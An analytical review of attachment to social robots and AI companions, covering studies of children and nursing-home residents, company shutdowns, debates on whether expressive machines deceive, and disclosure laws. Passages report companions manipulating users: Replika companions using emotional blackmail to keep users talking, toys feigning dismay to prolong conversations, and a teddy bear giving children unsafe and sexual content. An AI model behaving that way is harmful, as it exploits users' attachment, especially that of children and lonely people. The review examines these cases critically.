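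Blair, aged nine, first said that Cog was alive because it moved on its own. After moving it herself from a computer, she said that it felt more alive, "maybe because this time I got to move it". She also thought that losing the use of its arm had hurt its feelings. According to a footnote in the paper, a few children had seen the robots as machines from the start, and the demonstration confirmed their view. It may have strengthened whatever attitude a child already had.

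Turkle and colleagues compare the demonstration to telling a child that a best friend's mind consists of electrical impulses and chemical reactions. The child may accept this and stay friends. The comparison assumes that the children understood the explanation, but a nine-year-old may not see in one session how a program could account for everything Cog did. Some children may also have been pretending, particularly when an adult asked them how the robot felt.

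The study was exploratory, and the paper reports what "most" or "many" children did without giving numbers. No comparison group played with Cog a second time without the explanation, so the study could not have detected a modest effect of the explanation. It does show that some children keep treating a robot as a companion after an expert has shown them how it works.

The paper also argues that Kismet and Cog have a special hold on children, who feel that even a faulty Kismet could connect with them but don't feel this about a broken Furby or Aibo. The study did not test this, and another of Turkle's studies makes it doubtful. She gave Furbies to 30 children to take home. When the toys began to break, most of the children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured". Although these children had lived with the toy, while the visitors to MIT had known Kismet for less than an hour,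 a Furby's expressions are far simpler than Kismet's.

### Paro and robot dolls in nursing homes

Turkle also studied robots in nursing homes in Massachusetts. Ruth, a 72-year-old resident, was depressed because her son had broken off contact with her. She stroked Paro, the robotic seal, and told it, "Yes, you're sad, aren't you. It's tough out there." In *Diary*, an essay for the London Review of Books, Turkle (2006) wrote that Ruth was trying to comfort herself as well as the robot, and that she felt understood.

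Ruth's words show only that she attributed sadness to Paro and consoled it. Turkle inferred that Ruth felt understood in return, but Ruth might have said the same things to a cat without expecting it to understand.

Other residents described more clearly what they got from a robot. Andy, 74, kept a robotic baby doll called My Real Baby in his room and thought something in its eyes resembled his ex-wife. Seeing its face in the morning made him feel somebody was watching over him. Jonathan, also 74, wished his doll were smarter, because he would rather discuss his problems with a robot than a person. "The robot wouldn't criticize me," he said.

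Richard, a former colleague of Turkle's, took the opposite view. A car accident had left him severely disabled, and some of the aides at his rehabilitation centre had hurt him, one by pulling his hair. He agreed that a robot would never do that, but he still preferred the cruel aide because she was a person with a story he could find out.

Turkle did not claim to be a detached observer. Medical Xpress (2006) reported on a lecture in which she said that parts of her research "gave me the chills" and that she was struggling to find an open voice. Her articles describe the residents who reacted most strikingly, and readers cannot tell how many others quickly lost interest. *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, the trial by Robinson and her colleagues in which loneliness fell, supports one of Turkle's milder observations, that Paro gives residents something to talk about. Residents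 talked about Paro more than about the home's dog, and touched it more.

Attachment can be easier to see when the machine is taken away. Turkle reports that Cynthia Breazeal felt a sharp sense of loss when she finished her doctorate and had to leave Kismet at the laboratory. A ten-year-old who overheard that the robot was staying objected, "But Cynthia is Kismet's mother."

### Aibo: funerals for a robot dog

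Turkle's 2006 essay quotes a woman who thought Sony's robot dog Aibo was better than a real dog, partly because "it won't die suddenly and make you feel very sad". Sony had announced a few months earlier that it would stop making Aibo. The company kept repairing the dogs until 2014. After that, owners had to rely on independent repairers and second-hand parts.

One Japanese repair business offered Buddhist funeral rites for Aibo robot dogs. Carter, Reig and colleagues explain in *Death of a Robot* that owners could pay their respects there, and that robots beyond repair could supply parts for others. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites the mourning ceremonies as evidence that people suffer when a company ends support for a companion. The ceremonies show that some owners cared about their robots, but not that they thought of Aibo as alive or grieved for it as they would for a pet,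 because Japanese temples also hold services for old dolls and broken sewing needles.

### Jibo: a farewell written by the company

An old Aibo could run as long as its parts lasted, but Jibo, the small tabletop robot that Scassellati's team used with autistic children, depended on its maker's servers. Breazeal founded the company in 2012, and the robot went on sale in 2017 for about $900 but sold poorly. According to Futurism, the company laid off most of its employees in June 2018 and sold its assets that November. The buyer was SQN Venture Partners, a New York investment firm, according to The Robot Report.

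In early 2019 the social robot Jibo told its owners that its servers would soon be shut down. It thanked them "very, very much for having me around" and asked them to say hello for it to the robots of the future. Xconomy's *Jibo's Last Dance, and the Social Robot's Hope for the Afterlife* describes how scriptwriters and voice artists worked on the message while animators prepared a final dance. Some of the grief that followed may therefore have been a response to a skilfully written farewell, and a plain email with the same information might have upset fewer people.

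One mother told a reporter that Jibo used to interrupt her conference calls and she and her husband had been talking about moving it to an empty guest bedroom. When she heard about the shutdown, she said, "My heart broke" (Taipei Times, 2019). She compared Jibo to a husband's annoying dog that you discover you loved all along. In the essay *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*, another owner described the pain of watching the robot lose its abilities one by one.

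The mother's account suggests that people may not notice their attachment to a machine until they are about to lose it. But the loss itself may have created much of the feeling, since people often value a thing more when it is taken away. In 2020 a subsidiary of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT took over Jibo's technology, with plans to use it in health care and education.

### Do people mourn expressive robots more?

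Carter and colleagues compared how people on Twitter reacted to the end of three robots, the deaths of three celebrities and three famous animals, and the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral. The robots were Jibo and Kuri, two small social robots for the home, and Opportunity, a NASA rover that had spent 15 years on Mars. The researchers removed names and other identifying details from the tweets and asked 354 people what each tweet was about. They also analysed the wording of a larger set of tweets.

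| Subject | Judged to be about a human | "It" as a share of pronouns counted | Tweets with "R.I.P." or "rest in peace" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three celebrities | 92–96% | 7–21% | 51–72% |
| Three animals | 76–85% | 10–11% | 52–56% |
| Opportunity | 63% | 30% | 9% |
| Notre-Dame | 54% | 59% | 0.4% |
| Jibo | 45% | 48% | 5% |
| Kuri | 38% | 63% | 4% |

The figures in the first column are high partly because participants guessed "human" for 74% of all the tweets, although only 32% were about people. Even so, tweets about Jibo sounded less like mourning for a person than tweets about a cathedral did. The rover Opportunity had no social abilities, and hardly anyone who mourned it had seen it, but people often wrote to it directly. Of the tweets about Opportunity that contained "you", 73% addressed the rover, compared with 22% (eight of 36) for Jibo.

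Carter and colleagues suggest that Opportunity's fame and long service explain the difference. Their results show that people can mourn a robot publicly and in personal terms even if it does not imitate human expression. The study provides much less evidence about owners, because the researchers found only 192 suitable tweets about Jibo, many of them probably from people who had never lived with one.

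### Moxie: a companion for children closes down

Moxie was a blue robot about a foot tall, with large green eyes and the voice of a boy of about eight. Its maker, Embodied, sold it for $799 to help children practise skills such as taking turns, making eye contact and managing their emotions. In December 2024 the company announced that it was closing. In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied blamed an investor who had withdrawn at the last minute, and warned that Moxie would stop working entirely, probably within days. The company could not offer refunds, but it provided a letter to help parents explain the news to their children.

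Aftermath reported that parents had posted videos of children and adults in tears, asking Moxie what would happen now. AppleInsider reproduced a post about a father who had to break the news to his daughter. The post said that to a child it felt like the death of a family member.

These reports show real distress, but they come from very few families. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, searched TikTok, YouTube and Instagram and found 11 separate videos about the shutdown, although Moxie had reached tens of thousands of American families. Most parents would not film a crying child and post the video, so far more children could have been upset. Most children may also have got over the loss quickly, or had already stopped playing with the robot. Nobody appears to have followed up with them.

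Yang and colleagues then showed four of the clips to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible for the children's suffering. They most often named the company, but also blamed parents, developers, marketers and the government. They were almost evenly divided over whether the service should have to continue. Their answers are useful to legislators as a record of what adults think after watching the saddest clips, but they are not evidence about the children.

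Embodied had told owners that nobody could reproduce Moxie's functions without the company's servers, but some weeks later it released software that did. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* explained that owners could run the robot from a home computer if they updated the robot before the servers stopped at the end of January 2025. The company offered no technical support and referred owners to a discussion forum. A child could therefore keep using the robot only if a parent saw the message in time and could follow the instructions. *Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) examined the company's announcements and owners' online reactions, and concluded that the lack of a planned ending had left parents with both emotional and technical work.

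Yang and colleagues describe a four-year study of 19 families with a robot that had helped their children learn to read. Eighteen of the families kept the robot after the children had outgrown it. They continued to charge it and gave it a place in the home.

### Replika: the same face with different words

An update can feel like a loss even if the machine keeps running. Replika is an app in which people talk to a companion that appears as an animated character. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. Around the same time, Luka stopped the companions from taking part in erotic role-play. Many users complained that their companion had turned cold or seemed like somebody else. In March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

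In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how users reacted to a change in the companion app. Users who felt that their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn the old one and to value the new one less. In further studies, users of companion apps reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and said they would mourn losing it more than losing various other products.

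People who post about an app or volunteer for a study of it are probably among its keenest users, so these results may not apply to everyone who has tried Replika. Some of the anger may also have come from customers who had paid for a feature and lost it. But Luka changed what the companions would say and kept their faces, so users mainly missed a way of talking. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) report in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that people also describe grief comparable to losing a person when ChatGPT changes, and most people use ChatGPT as text on a screen. Strong attachment therefore does not require an expressive face, though a face may make attachment more likely or more intense.

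### Talking toys and Ani

Several companies now put language models into toys. The American consumer group PIRG tested some of them for its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy, told the testers where to find knives and matches, and discussed sexual practices in detail during longer conversations. FoloToy temporarily withdrew the bear after the report came out. Some toys also acted dismayed when a tester said it was time to leave.

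The testers were adults looking for failures, so the report does not show how often a child would hear such things. But one conversation is enough to show that a toy's safeguards can fail. The toy's show of dismay is more relevant to expressive design. Like the crying humanoid's tears, it does not help the machine work and only prolongs the conversation.

Animated companions for adults can turn closeness into a game. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added Ani, a flirtatious anime-style young woman, to its Grok app. The app keeps a score of Ani's affection for the user, and a high enough score unlocks more revealing clothes. Bickmore and Picard also designed Laura to grow closer to users over a series of conversations, but they did it to encourage exercise and measured whether it worked. Published accounts of Ani mostly describe how the character behaves and provide little evidence of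 how it affects users.

### How common is attachment?

Surveys can reach people who don't post videos or talk to reporters. In 2025 the American organisation Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. Almost three quarters had tried an AI companion, and about half used one at least a few times a month. Around a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with their friends, but 80% of those who used companions spent more time with real friends than with the AI. Enjoying a conversation is also a much weaker sign of attachment than the grief that some Replika users described.

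The China Youth and Children Research Center ran a larger survey in 2025, of more than 8,500 minors, with a more worrying result. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), over 60% had used AI, and more than 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. Xinhua does not make clear whether the second figure is a share of all the children or only of those who had used AI, in which case it would be about 12% of the whole sample.

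Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. A teenager who has just had an argument may want to avoid people for an evening without wanting to give them up. Neither survey's headline figures separate companions with a face or body from plain text chatbots, so they cannot show whether expressive design makes dependence more common. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, note that little data yet exists on what happens when children form relationships with AI. The Chinese survey questioned children only once, and some who preferred AI may already have been lonely when they started using it.

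## Is an expressive machine deceptive? Arguments and replies

If Ruth, the nursing-home resident who consoled Paro, meant what she said, she was mistaken, because the robot was not sad. Nobody had lied to her, and she seems to have taken some comfort from the exchange. Philosophers and designers disagree about whether a case like this involves deception and, if it does, whether anyone has done wrong.

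### Comfort that rests on a false belief

The best-known argument against robot companions comes from a philosopher and an aged-care consultant. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines*, reason roughly as follows:

1. Robots cannot care about anyone. Caring responses, such as tears at a friend's suffering, make sense only in a creature that shares human frailty.
2. If a robot makes people feel cared for, this is usually because they believe, perhaps without noticing, that it has qualities it lacks.
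3. People want to be loved and cared for, and not merely to believe that they are.
4. Comfort that depends on such a belief therefore does not make them better off.
5. Anyone who sets out to produce it is manipulating them, even if the aim is to make them happy.

Sparrow and Sparrow support the third step with a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a machine could give people convincing experiences of a better life. Most people would refuse to swap their real life for it. Sparrow and Sparrow accept that there would presumably be nothing wrong with robot companions that really felt affection, and that people might enjoy a robot without any delusion, but they compare this enjoyment to having an interesting view from the window. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) later described a future in which robots do all the caring for very old people and called it a dystopia,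 arguing that welfare has objective elements besides happiness.

The second step is the weakest because it makes a psychological claim that may be false. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper point out that Paro can comfort people who don't believe it is a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) describe their view in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* in order to dispute it. The large Australian trial gives Sorell and Draper some support, since a switched-off Paro did about as well as a working one for mood and agitation. Any comfort the switched-off robot gave can't have come from a display of feeling, although some residents may have taken even that for an animal.

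Nozick's machine is also a poor comparison for fifteen minutes with a robotic seal, because a person can refuse to spend a whole life in an illusion and still see some good in a brief one. The comparison works better if robots replace people. Sparrow and Sparrow predicted that care homes short of money would use robots to cut staff, and noted that cleaners provide much of the human contact that some residents get. Losing that contact is a serious objection, but it would apply equally to a robot that deceived nobody.

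Sparrow and Sparrow proposed letting a representative group of older people settle the matter. The group would question experts on both sides and then choose between robots and realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from human carers. Sparrow and Sparrow thought the group would reject most caring roles for robots. Jonathan, who wished his robot doll were smarter because it would not criticise him, might have voted to accept them.

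### Performed care

Turkle worries more about what happens if everyone gets used to exchanges like Ruth's than about Ruth's mistake. In her 2006 essay, she argued that robots such as Paro use cues like eye contact to make people feel they are in a relationship, although "Paro understood nothing". Such a machine can seem alive without ever disappointing, and Turkle asked what "loving" would come to mean if people grew used to it. They may come to accept the performance as enough and look less hard for other ways to care for the old and the young.

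Turkle's evidence for this is suggestive at most. At a museum exhibition about Darwin, several children told her that a robot would have done as well as the live Galapagos turtle, which just sat there, and that visitors needn't be told it was a robot. But a child who doesn't care whether a museum animal is real may still care whether a friend is. A nine-year-old said that her Furby had "a Furby kind of alive, not an animal kind of alive". Turkle took this as a sign that children might one day speak of a robot kind of love. It could equally mean that children create a new category for robots without changing their idea of living things. Only a study that followed children for years could show whether they come to expect less of people.

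In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), Danaher gives a more radical reply, rejecting the assumption that a robot's feelings must be fake because nothing lies behind them. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so a woman judges whether her partner loves her by how he behaves over time. Danaher thinks people should judge robots in the same way. If a robot's behaviour is consistent and complete enough, they have good reason to treat its affection as genuine. He calls this view "ethical behaviourism" and intends it as a claim about evidence, not about what feelings are. Some object that only a creature with a brain can feel. Danaher asks them to imagine a person who has no brain tissue but acts like everyone else, and doubts that anyone would dismiss that person's feelings.

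This argument does little to defend the robots that people have actually met. Danaher himself says that painted eyes are no evidence that a robot can see, and that one should check whether it follows people around the room or can describe their clothes. Paro's sympathy fails any comparable test, because nothing in its behaviour suggested that it understood what Ruth's son had done. People can also learn how a machine's expressions are produced, which is evidence they don't have about each other. For example, the rule behind Ellie's "I'm sorry" explains the words better than sorrow does.

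Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whom Danaher discusses, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They hold that emotional signals exist to help two parties coordinate, so a signal is good or bad depending on whether it does that, whatever is going on inside the sender. Such signals work quickly and automatically, without any false belief. This account fits Kismet's look of fear, which signalled people to move back, but it is a poor defence of a robot that looks sad when there is nothing to coordinate.

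### What a robot can mislead people about

Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception by what the misleading signal is about:

- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. A medical robot might exaggerate a patient's illness to sell unnecessary treatment.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or feeling that it lacks.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity that the robot has. For example, a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on filming.

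Danaher would judge a robot's lies about the outside world by the rules that already apply to people. As a behaviourist, he thinks a show of feeling is usually not deception. He criticises hidden capacities most strongly, drawing on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's contrast between "thin" relations, such as a purchase, and the "thick" relations of friends and family, who share a history and owe each other loyalty. Some companies market robots as friends, and Danaher thinks they should then accept the duties of friendship. On this view, secretly filming owners through a companion robot for a marketing department is a betrayal, which is worse than ordinary tracking by a website.

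Danaher adds that this explanation works only for people who accept that a robot's friendly signals can be genuine. If all such relationships are fake, he argues, there is nothing to betray. That seems mistaken. A con artist's victim feels betrayed because the friendship was fake. A critic who thinks robot affection is always fake can still agree with Danaher about the hidden camera, and can say that the company also did wrong by faking the affection.

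### One-sided bonds

Danaher suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals of affection serve. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz raised the same issue in a 2011 book chapter. He argued that robots that seem to act on their own lead people to form emotional bonds with them, and that because the robot cannot feel anything for its owner, whoever controls it can exploit the attachment, for instance to sell things.

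Unlike Sparrow and Sparrow's argument, this one does not require users to hold a false belief. Sharkey and Sharkey cite research on people's attachment to vacuum cleaners and remote-controlled bomb-disposal robots, which hardly anyone mistakes for living things. Such exploitation already occurs. Babel and colleagues cite research in which Replika companions used emotional blackmail to keep users talking.

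The natural reply is that one-sided bonds are common and mostly harmless. Children love teddy bears, and nobody thinks the bear should love them back. On this view, the danger lies in who controls the machine, since a connected toy, unlike a teddy bear, can pass on what a child confides in it. Danaher mentions the option of holding the makers of some robots to the duties of a lawyer or trustee, who must put the client's interests first. This would address much of Scheutz's concern but would not prevent all the harm that bonds can do. The children who lost Moxie suffered because its maker ran out of money, and a duty of loyalty would not have kept the company in business.

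Scheutz proposed that the law should require robots to remind people continually that they are machines without emotions, or else that engineers should give robots emotions or a sense of morality. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that either would work. People might become attached despite the reminders, and the reminders could spoil the comfort that some patients get from a robotic pet. The attempts at machine morality they reviewed worked only in very narrow settings, such as deciding whether to remind a patient about medicine. The reminders also seem inconsistent with Scheutz's own argument that knowing a machine has no feelings doesn't stop people from caring about it.

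### Deception that nobody intended

Roboticists often answer the charge of deception by saying that they never meant to fool anyone. Sharkey and Sharkey think that someone who believes a robot loves them has been deceived, even if nobody intended it. The viceroy butterfly deceives birds without intending to, by looking like an inedible species. Toymakers didn't design baby dolls for people with dementia, but some patients who receive one believe it is a real baby and give up their own bed so that it can sleep.

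Sharkey and Sharkey judge such deception by its effects on individuals and society, without concluding that all of it is wrong. They hold developers and sellers partly responsible for harm they should have foreseen. One danger is that relatives visit less because they assume a robot is meeting an older person's need for company. Another is that people overestimate what the robot understands. A robot left in charge of a child might be unable to tell whether the child has picked up scissors for a craft project or to poke them into a toaster. *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021) also judges deception by its effects on the recipient, and calls for more attention to its long-term consequences.

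Sorell and Draper define deception more strictly. For them, it requires someone who intends to create a false belief, and in robotics it is wrong when it manipulates people for the deceiver's benefit. Ordinary usage partly supports them, since few people would call a doll manufacturer a deceiver. But much of this disagreement is about what the word means. If a robot pet makes an old man neglect his friends, its designers' good intentions don't make him any better off.

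The more serious difficulty for Sharkey and Sharkey is that their argument depends on how robots affect people, so it needs evidence of those effects. On the risk to babies, they cite Romanian orphanages and Harry Harlow's experiments, in which young monkeys grew up with "mothers" made of wire or cloth. Those cases show the effects of severe deprivation, but they are weak evidence about the effects of an hour a day with a robot. Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that they are speculating and that nobody could ethically run the decisive experiment. Judging robots by their effects also means accepting one that creates false beliefs but does people good.

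### The comparison with fiction

Designers have often defended expressive machines by comparing them to a performance. In 1993 the interface designer Bruce Tognazzini, who had worked at Apple, compared his profession to stage magic. A magician's audience doesn't feel cheated, because the supernatural powers belong to the character and not to the performer. In the same way, he wrote, the warmth belongs to a character that designers create, while the computer is "nothing but a very fast idiot". His condition was that designers must be honest outside the show.

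Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, wants to drop the contrast between the real machine and the illusion. He describes the use of a social robot as a joint performance by designer, user and machine. The performance depends on the user's contribution, so the user isn't a passive victim. He thinks the right question is whether taking part is good for the people involved.

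This account includes the user's part in the performance, which the other arguments leave out. The children who decided that a broken Kismet was shy, or spoke Korean, created much of the performance themselves. But the account makes it hard to say what a deceived person gets wrong. Coeckelbergh accepts that claiming a machine really has emotions is a problem, which seems to bring back the distinction he wanted to do without. The performers are also unequal. He notes that a company collecting data is performing too, and a user can hardly share responsibility for a part of the performance that the company hides.

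Turkle once held a version of the fiction view. In the 1970s she thought that people who confided in the chatbot Eliza did so in a spirit of "as if", much as they might write in a diary. She changed her mind after the arrival of toys and robots that seemed to need care, because people then wanted the machine to care about them in return. Herbert Clark's work suggests that many adults can still engage with the fiction and step back from it. The comparison with fiction therefore holds only for people who can do this.

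### Dementia

*Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies with 558 participants and found that many people alternated between seeing the robot as a machine and as a living thing. One man told Paro that he loved it and, while scratching its tummy, said, "There are his batteries. He's not dead yet." Another person felt sorry for a robotic cat with "two broken legs" and added that it was a good job it wasn't real. These people seem to have been playing along knowingly, as the fiction reply requires.

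Other people responded to the robots as if they were alive. A woman with severe dementia tried to undress a crying robot baby, apparently to check its diaper, and another participant worried, "I can't breastfeed him." Some people became distressed because a robotic cat kept meowing and they could not work out what it wanted. One participant's view of a robotic cat changed from day to day, and its purring and breathing made it seem more real.

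Wang and colleagues distinguish willingly suspending disbelief from doing so unawares. They suggest that everyone quickly forms the impression that a purring, moving thing is alive, and that most people correct it on reflection. Dementia can weaken this correction. Someone who understands one day that a robotic cat is not alive may not understand it the next, so explaining this once, or obtaining consent once, is not enough.

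Staff also influence what people believe. Only seven of the 26 studies described how staff or researchers introduced the robot. Four presented it as a robot, one treated it like a human baby, and two left the matter open or varied the description. In five of the 13 studies that reported what staff or researchers said later on, they kept up the impression that the robot was alive, for example by telling participants that Paro liked them. None of the 26 studies reported explaining the robot's nature to participants afterwards.

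The review can't show which features of a robot mislead people, because most of the studies let participants play freely with a complete robot, and most of the reports about what they believed came from carers or researchers. It also has the least evidence about people with severe dementia, who are most at risk. Of the 164 participants the review could count by severity, 57% had mild dementia and 13% had severe dementia.

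Strict honesty is not the norm in dementia care. Wang and colleagues mention a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping. They accept that using a robot could be justified even if it deceives someone, if the benefit is much greater than the risk, but they leave open who should decide. Paro's measured advantage over a plush toy was small, so there is little benefit to weigh against the distress some residents feel. Wang and colleagues advise checking how the person is that day, introducing the robot by describing some of what it does, and going along with a resident's fantasy without encouraging it.

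### Young children

Sharkey and Sharkey think the comparison with a magic show is also weak for very young children. Yet children are good at make-believe, and a child who gives a doll a cup of tea usually knows the cup is empty. According to Turkle, a rag doll does only what the child imagines, while a robotic doll cries or says "Hug me!" on its own, so the child no longer controls the story.

Children also may not know that someone else is controlling the robot. Most of those who met Robovie did not believe that a person was controlling it, so they can't have been enjoying its complaints as an actor's performance. Showing children Cog's computers also did little to change their minds.

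A child who speaks of "a Furby kind of alive", however, has not simply mistaken a toy for an animal. Babel and colleagues compare the situation to Santa Claus and ask when and how adults should tell a child that the machine is not a person. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because parents decide what Santa says and can end the story when they like. They have much less control over a toy that runs on a language model, and may not know what it has been saying.

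### Shneiderman, Maes and the question of control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objected to human-like interfaces even if they fooled nobody. He argued that people should be able to understand, predict and control their software, as they can when they drag a file into a folder and see it land there. He named this style of interface "direct manipulation". In his view, a program that presents itself as a person makes it harder to see what the program can do. It also blurs responsibility, because users may credit or blame the character for results that depend on them or on the people who built it. He often pointed out that banks had once given cash machines names such as Tillie the Teller, and that plain machines eventually replaced them.

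In 1997 Shneiderman debated the issue at two conferences with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who built software agents that filtered information and made recommendations. Maes replied that computers had become too complex for untrained users to carry out every step themselves. Users would have to delegate some tasks, while still being able to see what the software was doing and overrule it. She also pointed out that an agent did not need a face or a personality.

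That last point supports delegation but not the face, so it leaves much of what Shneiderman said about human-like design unchallenged. But later experiments suggest that removing the face would not solve the problem he raised. People followed a robot with no face through smoke, and giving a financial chatbot a photograph and a human name made little difference to how much people trusted it.

A robot's face can even serve Shneiderman's purpose, as Kismet's look of fear did by making the robot easier to predict and control. By his standard, an expressive cue is useful if it accurately shows something about the machine that the user needs to know. That would allow a robot to look doubtful when its information is unreliable, but not to cry when it needs nothing.

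### Four levels of claimed humanness

Babel and colleagues try to turn this debate into a tool for designers. They classify machines by what they claim about themselves, and ask for stronger justification the more a machine claims. The framework leaves out what users read into a machine.

| Level | What the machine claims | Example | When it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing human | A silent cleaning robot | Cleaning, delivery, search and rescue |
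| 1: transparent | Human-like features, with reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that says "I am just a robot" | Most uses |
| 2: implicit | Human-like features and aims of its own, without a correction | A coach that says "I believe in you!" | With a strong reason, such as health or learning |
| 3: explicit | Feelings, beliefs or a lasting self | A companion that says it misses its user | Rare cases, such as preventing a suicide |

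At every level, the user or a guardian should first consent in a proper conversation about the aims, methods and risks. This requirement goes further than the legal duties to disclose that a user is dealing with a machine.

Babel and colleagues don't classify Kismet, and it is hard to place. It spoke no words, but they hold that even a speechless machine claims human likeness if its movements convey goals or emotions. Kismet did not remind anyone that it was a machine, which rules out Level 1. Breazeal wrote that it had no feelings, but in a thesis that visitors had not read. The framework doesn't settle whether a facial expression counts as an explicit claim to have emotions. If it does, Kismet's displays of fear and sorrow would put it at Level 3, and otherwise at Level 2. At Level 3, Kismet would need the kind of justification reserved for saving lives, although it was a harmless research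 robot.

The businesslike version of Laura fits Level 2, for which Babel and colleagues use exercise coaches as an example. The relational version's sympathy and its talk about the relationship come close to claiming feelings and a lasting self. Under the framework, a coach may imply more than is true if this helps people live more healthily. The relational version did not lead to more exercise, so on this evidence the extra claims were not justified.

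A robot that cries during a conversation belongs at Level 3, because tears have hardly any meaning except as a sign of feeling. The framework would make no exception for an entertainment robot, although nobody is troubled when an actor cries on stage. One weakness of the framework is that it classifies machines by what they claim, which can't show how strongly people respond. Babel and colleagues say that a single corrective statement can bring a vacuum cleaner that professes love back to Level 1. By the same rule, a crying robot could drop two levels by saying that it is only a machine, but the person watching might feel just as guilty as before. Babel and colleagues call their framework a preliminary draft and say that it needs empirical work.

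### If machines might have feelings

The framework rests on the assumption that no present machine has emotions or intentions, so any claim to have them is false. Babel and colleagues say in a footnote that they are agnostic about whether AI could be sentient, but in the main text they call artificial selfhood "an explicit lie". These positions are inconsistent, because an agnostic can say only that the claim is unsupported.

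Engineers know how older machines such as Kismet and Laura were made to express fear and sympathy, and nothing in either program gives much reason to suspect that it feels anything. It is harder to be sure about a large language model, because nobody fully understands how it works. Its words are weak evidence either way, since it learned from text by people who have feelings and would probably produce emotional language whether or not it had feelings itself.

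Uncertainty about whether a machine has feelings would change what counts as honest. A machine that says "I love you" would be making a claim without good evidence, which is still a reason to object, especially if the claim helps to sell a subscription. But Babel and colleagues recommend reminding people that a robot cannot really love things, and that would also go beyond the evidence. If the machine did have feelings, the reminder would fit Danaher's definition of hidden state deception. It would be more accurate to say that nobody knows of good evidence that the machine feels anything, and that its expressions are not such evidence.

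If a machine could return a person's attachment, the first step of Sparrow and Sparrow's argument would fail, as they acknowledge. The concerns about exploitation, harm and control would remain, because a company can misuse a person's attachment whether or not the machine returns it. Turning the machine off or making it cry for an audience would also raise the question of what people owe it.

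## Design limits and legal rules, and whether they work

Lawmakers have regulated what companies tell users and do with users' feelings, but have mostly not addressed whether a machine could feel anything. Most of these rules are untested.

### Telling people that they face a machine

In 2010 two British research councils brought experts together to write five principles of robotics. Under the fourth, designers should not deceive and exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". In its commentary, the group accepted that a robot may seem intelligent as long as anyone dealing with it can find out what it is. The group feared that a manufacturer might claim a robot pet had needs so that an attached owner would spend more money. The principles are not legally binding, but several governments have since required disclosure by law.

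Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists humanoid robots and companion devices among the systems covered, and says people must be informed no later than the first interaction.

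Under the EU AI Act, a company need not tell people they are dealing with an AI system if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", as Pinsent Masons quotes the Act. Some robots may not qualify for this exception, even though most are visibly machines. Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act's Article 50 Transparency Guidelines* reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines contrasted robotic pets that mimic real animals with more obvious cases, such as characters in video games.

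This imagined person poorly represents those most likely to be misled, such as the woman with dementia who tried to undress a crying robot baby. The final guidelines call for special consideration of children and vulnerable people, according to TrustArc, but Article 50 does not require later reminders, which people with dementia may need.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If they know a user is a minor, they must always make this disclosure. They must also remind the minor at least every three hours of continuous use to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

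In *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services* (2026), the legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin explain that California's definition depends on whether a system can keep up a relationship with its user, which excludes voice assistants that don't. A talking companion robot like Moxie would therefore probably count, but Paro, which has no language, probably would not.

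China's *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), in force since 15 July 2026, go further. Providers must tell all users that they are dealing with an AI, not a person, and remind them to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must repeat the AI notice prominently, for example in a pop-up window. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describes the two-hour reminder as a rule for dependent users, but the Measures apply it to everyone.

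### Does disclosure weaken the response?

Disclosure has the largest effect when people would otherwise mistake the machine for a person. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and three colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as the company's proficient staff. When it disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot, sales fell by almost 80%. Customers were more curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

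Disclosure also weakens the effect of simulated empathy. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024) that messages written by an AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from an AI. This gives some support to Sparrow and Sparrow's suspicion that the comfort depends on what people believe about its source.

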